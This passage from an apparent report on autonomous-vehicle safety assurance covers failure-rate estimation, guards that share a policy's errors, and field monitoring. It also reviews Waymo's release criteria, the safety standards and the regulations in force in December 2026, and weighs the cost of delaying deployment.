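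It is hard to justify ending a search for failures, because testers who find nothing may have looked in the wrong place. Comparing the results of two search methods gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. Suppose one method finds 20 kinds and another finds 15, with 12 in common. The second method found 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%, so its 15 are probably about 60% of all kinds, which makes the total about 25. Together the methods found 23, so about 2 remain. If they had only 2 kinds in common, the same calculation would give a total of 150, with 117 still to find.

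The fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compared had very little overlap, which is closer to the second case. The estimate is also too low if both methods miss the same failures for the same reason, such as a simulator with perfect sensors. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo approves new releases. A related sign it lists is how often new scenarios with a high potential for injury still turn up.

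The tests used to bound the failure rate must also differ from those used to choose the policy. Suppose a developer has ten candidates, each of which would fail 3 times on average in a test. Each has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does. If the developer picks that one and applies the 3 ÷ p rule to the same test, the result will be too optimistic. A second test with new situations would probably reveal the candidate's failures.

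### Dividing the failure rate between policy and guard

Suppose the developer will tolerate one collision per 10 million lane changes, and divides this between the policy and the guard.

| Part of the budget | Limit |
|---|---|
| The policy chooses an unsafe lane change | 1 in 10,000 lane changes |
| The guard fails to stop it | 1 in 1,000 unsafe choices |
| Both happen | 1 in 10 million lane changes |

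This cautiously treats every unsafe lane change that gets past the guard as a collision, although other drivers often avoid one. The split seems to save testing. By the 3 ÷ p rule, the developer needs 30,000 lane changes without an unsafe choice, and the guard must catch 3,000 unsafe choices without a miss. Testing the whole system directly would take 30 million lane changes without a collision.

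But the two limits can be multiplied only if the guard works as well when the policy is wrong as it does at other times. Suppose 5% of the policy's unsafe choices involve a motorcycle that is hidden behind a lorry from both the cameras and the guard's radar. The guard misses all of these and 1 in 1,000 of the rest, so its miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

The collision rate is then about 1 in 196,000 lane changes, 51 times the limit. The guard may still pass its own test by catching every one of 3,000 unsafe lane changes that engineers stage in front of clearly visible cars.

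The developer could allow the guard to miss 1 in 2,000 of the policy's unsafe choices through causes that affect both the guard and the policy, and another 1 in 2,000 through the guard's own faults. To check this, the developer has to test the guard on mistakes the policy really makes. The policy makes one such mistake in every 10,000 lane changes, so collecting 3,000 of them in ordinary driving takes 30 million lane changes, as many as testing the whole system.

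The split therefore saves testing only if the developer can collect the policy's mistakes faster, for instance with a guided search in simulation, and weight them by how often they would occur. A simulator can include a hidden motorcycle only if someone has thought of it. The amendment described by GlobalAutoRegs would also have manufacturers describe how the car responds to failures, including through redundant and diverse systems. Describing two different sensors is useful but doesn't show how often they fail together.

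### What monitoring can catch after release

Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 lane changes a day. If the policy is within its budget, the guard cancels up to about 10 of them. If an update doubles the policy's error rate, the number of cancellations rises to about 20, and the developer should notice within a few days.

This count would miss hidden motorcycles, because the guard doesn't react to them. At a rate of 1 in 196,000 lane changes, the first sign of the problem would be a collision after about two days. The developer needs a signal that doesn't depend on the policy or the guard, such as a later review of recordings in which a vehicle behind braked hard. Outside reports can also provide this signal, as they did in Waymo's school-bus case.

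Favarò and colleagues describe ways to limit the harm if a release turns out worse than expected. Waymo introduces each release gradually, sets a maximum mileage for the fleet, and decides how to divide those miles among cities. If tests have shown only that the collision rate is below one per million lane changes, a cap of 100,000 lane changes keeps the expected number of collisions below 0.1. The cap limits the total harm but does not reduce the risk to a motorcyclist beside one of the cars when it changes lanes.

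### What the standards and methods require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a working sensor can't see through glare. A misplaced decision boundary fits this description well. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to shrink the hazardous groups, both known and unknown. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that developers have to set acceptance criteria, which define when a risk becomes unreasonable.

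UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and lists the topics the case must address, including machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, applies specifically to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) is more of a working method. The developer works through six stages, from safety requirements to deployment, and each produces part of a safety case for the learned component. If a test in a later stage fails, the developer returns to an earlier stage. AMLAS was written for networks that learn from labelled examples, so it relies heavily on requirements for data sets. A policy trained in a simulator doesn't have data sets in the same form.

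*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning policies. It replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, and applies AMLAS's data requirements to the simulator, which has to reproduce the real dynamics and cover the operating environment. It also assesses whole sequences of actions, because a single action is hard to label as safe or unsafe. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see while they build the system.

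Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. After 500 training episodes, both teams tested it.

| | Requirement | Developers, 1,000 random trials | Verifiers, 500 random trials | Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones | At most 20 steps | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
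| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle met all three requirements in random tests but missed two of them when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to the planning stage. The example illustrates well why verifiers should choose their own tests, but it is weak evidence about this vehicle. A vehicle with a true success rate of 58% could easily score 60.2% in 1,000 trials, and one with a true rate of 60% could easily score 57.6% in 250. The time limit also applies to each mission, while the results are averages, and an average of 15.9 steps could include many missions that took more than 20.

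### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò and colleagues list Waymo's criteria for approving a release: system safety, cybersecurity, verification of requirements, collision avoidance, predicted collision risk, blocking of traffic, compliance with traffic rules, behaviour near pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, high-severity scenarios, worst-case grading of software bugs, risk management, and monitoring in the field. The people who run each assessment report to a committee of senior managers, which makes a recommendation to a safety board.

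The criteria cover most of the eight claims and in some respects go further. For example, Waymo can measure compliance with traffic rules per encounter as well as per mile. But the list appeared in May 2025, about three months before the release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses. The release presumably went through this review, so good criteria did not prevent a serious fault.

Waymo's board also forms an overall judgement across the criteria. None takes formal priority, although a single event has sometimes blocked a release. This approach makes sense where several tests measure the same thing and a strong result in one can make up for a weak result in another. It makes less sense when a guard shares the policy's errors, because a low predicted collision rate may depend on that guard.

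Outsiders can't check the judgement because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, though they want industry and regulators to agree on minimum benchmarks later. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment. ISO 21448, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS don't set a general failure rate either, so two developers could follow the same standard and accept very different risks.

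### What the law requires in December 2026

| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Evidence about learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Not yet in force | Only as part of the whole vehicle's safety case |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force for fully automated vehicles | Only as part of the whole vehicle's assessment |
| EU AI Act | Its high-risk requirements don't apply directly to cars | Robustness requirements for high-risk systems, which can include traffic control |
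| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 | Only through a test of the whole vehicle |
| US federal rules | No safety standard for automated driving | None before sale |

A UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The binding part, Regulation 185, applies to countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel text for countries such as the United States, China and Canada is only a template for their own rules.

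Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says manufacturers will have to show that an automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They must submit a safety case to an authority, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report significant safety events after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. An authority could therefore ask how a learned policy behaves near its decision boundary, but a manufacturer might gain approval without measuring that behavior.

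The EU AI Act comes closest to addressing the weaknesses of learned policies. It requires high-risk systems to be robust and, where appropriate, protected against inputs designed to cause errors. But cars have their own approval rules, and the European Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new ones. The Act treats AI safety components in road traffic management as high-risk, so a system like the one near Nashville might have to meet requirements in Europe that a robotaxi would not. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

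Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires the government to set safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Much of the detail depends on later regulations.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which covers how well the software drives. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned rule on assessing automated driving. An advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes anything, is scheduled for October 2026. In its September 2026 strategy, the government promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. NHTSA is also rewriting its voluntary guidance and plans to include a chapter on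 safety cases. The public can comment until 31 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Safer than whom?

Most of these rules compare the car with a human driver, but the result depends heavily on which driver. Crash statistics describe the average driver, while the "competent and careful" driver in the rules is an ideal. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply this ideal, without presuming any approach to be better. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests use a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already watching the hazard.

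*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states the comparison as a formula, which has to hold at each level of injury:

k × λ(system) < λ(human).

λ is the number of injuries of that severity per hour or mile, and k is a safety factor. With k = 2, the car has to be more than twice as safe as human drivers. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the car can't prevent. That is fair only if the human figure leaves them out too. Suppose human drivers have 9 injury crashes per 10 million miles, 4 of them unavoidable, and the car has 7, also with 4 unavoidable. If only the car's figure leaves out the unavoidable crashes, the test is 2 × 3 < 9, and the car passes. If both do, the test is 2 × 3 < 5, and it fails.

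The comparison with human drivers also has to cover the same types of road. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain, while UN Regulation 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, does not. Motorways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads, so a lane-change policy that drives only on motorways can look safer than people just because of where it drives.

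Even a fair comparison can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers cause 90 collisions with cars and 10 with motorcycles, and the automated system causes 50 and 20 over the same distance. The total falls by 30%, but the risk doubles for motorcyclists, who never agreed to the exchange. Engineers can't settle this kind of choice alone. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) argues that society should take part in defining acceptable risk.

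An absolute target avoids having to choose which human driver to compare against. The EU regulation gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one per 300 million miles, about a third of the American rate. But showing this with 95% confidence would take about 900 million miles without a death, so no developer can do it before release. A limit on total deaths also doesn't protect motorcyclists in particular, and a separate limit for each hazard would protect them better.

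The standard may also rise over time. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the French GAMAB principle, which requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. If regulators applied it to robotaxis, a newcomer would have to match Waymo, not just the average driver.

### Who should check the evidence?

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would extend self-certification to safety cases. Manufacturers would certify that they had completed a safety case and provide it on request, but would not need approval first (Sidley, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). A subcommittee sent the bill to the full committee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026 (The Lobby News, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported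 that the committee had since passed a wider vehicle bill without major provisions on automated vehicles.

The case for self-certification is partly practical. Developers know their systems far better than any agency does, and they release software so often that approving each version could delay urgent fixes. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects and have to recall unsafe cars.

Critics object that regulators would see the evidence too late. In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) warned that the bill would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". Brooks also objected that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely, according to Smart Cities Dive.

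Under the present system, a regulator's check can begin after a car is already carrying passengers. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency is examining, among other things, whether Tesla was right to treat some standards as inapplicable. The standards in question do not cover how well the car drives.

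Independent review doesn't guarantee a good result either. If an authority only reads the safety case, it depends on the tests that the manufacturer chose to run. It would learn more by keeping some test scenarios secret, as the verifiers did in the example by Imrie and colleagues. For frequent updates, it could rerun those scenarios automatically and reserve a full review for large changes. Waymo's reviewers are independent of the people running the assessments, but they work for the company, which also decides how much risk to accept.

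### The cost of waiting

Delaying deployment also leads to more deaths if the system is safer than human drivers. At the current American rate, human drivers would cause about 1,020 deaths over 100 billion miles. If automated cars drove that distance each year, they would prevent about 200 deaths a year if they were 20% safer, but cause about 200 more if they turned out to be 20% more dangerous.

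In a 2017 model for RAND, Kalra and David Groves found that releasing self-driving cars only 10% safer than the average driver usually saved more lives over the following decades than waiting for nearly perfect ones. But this assumes that someone knows the cars are 10% safer. Showing a 20% reduction in the death rate would take 5 billion miles of driving, and showing a 10% reduction would take roughly four times as many. Before release, a developer can only infer such an improvement from simulation, injuries and near misses.

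The stakes are also much smaller for a new fleet. For a fleet driving 200 million miles a year, a 20% improvement saves about 0.4 lives annually, so a few months of extra testing would forgo only a fraction of that. More lives would be lost later if the delay held back the whole expansion. A developer can reduce that loss by starting with a small fleet and expanding only when the evidence supports it.

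Releasing a system too early can cause delay as well. After the San Francisco crash in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business.
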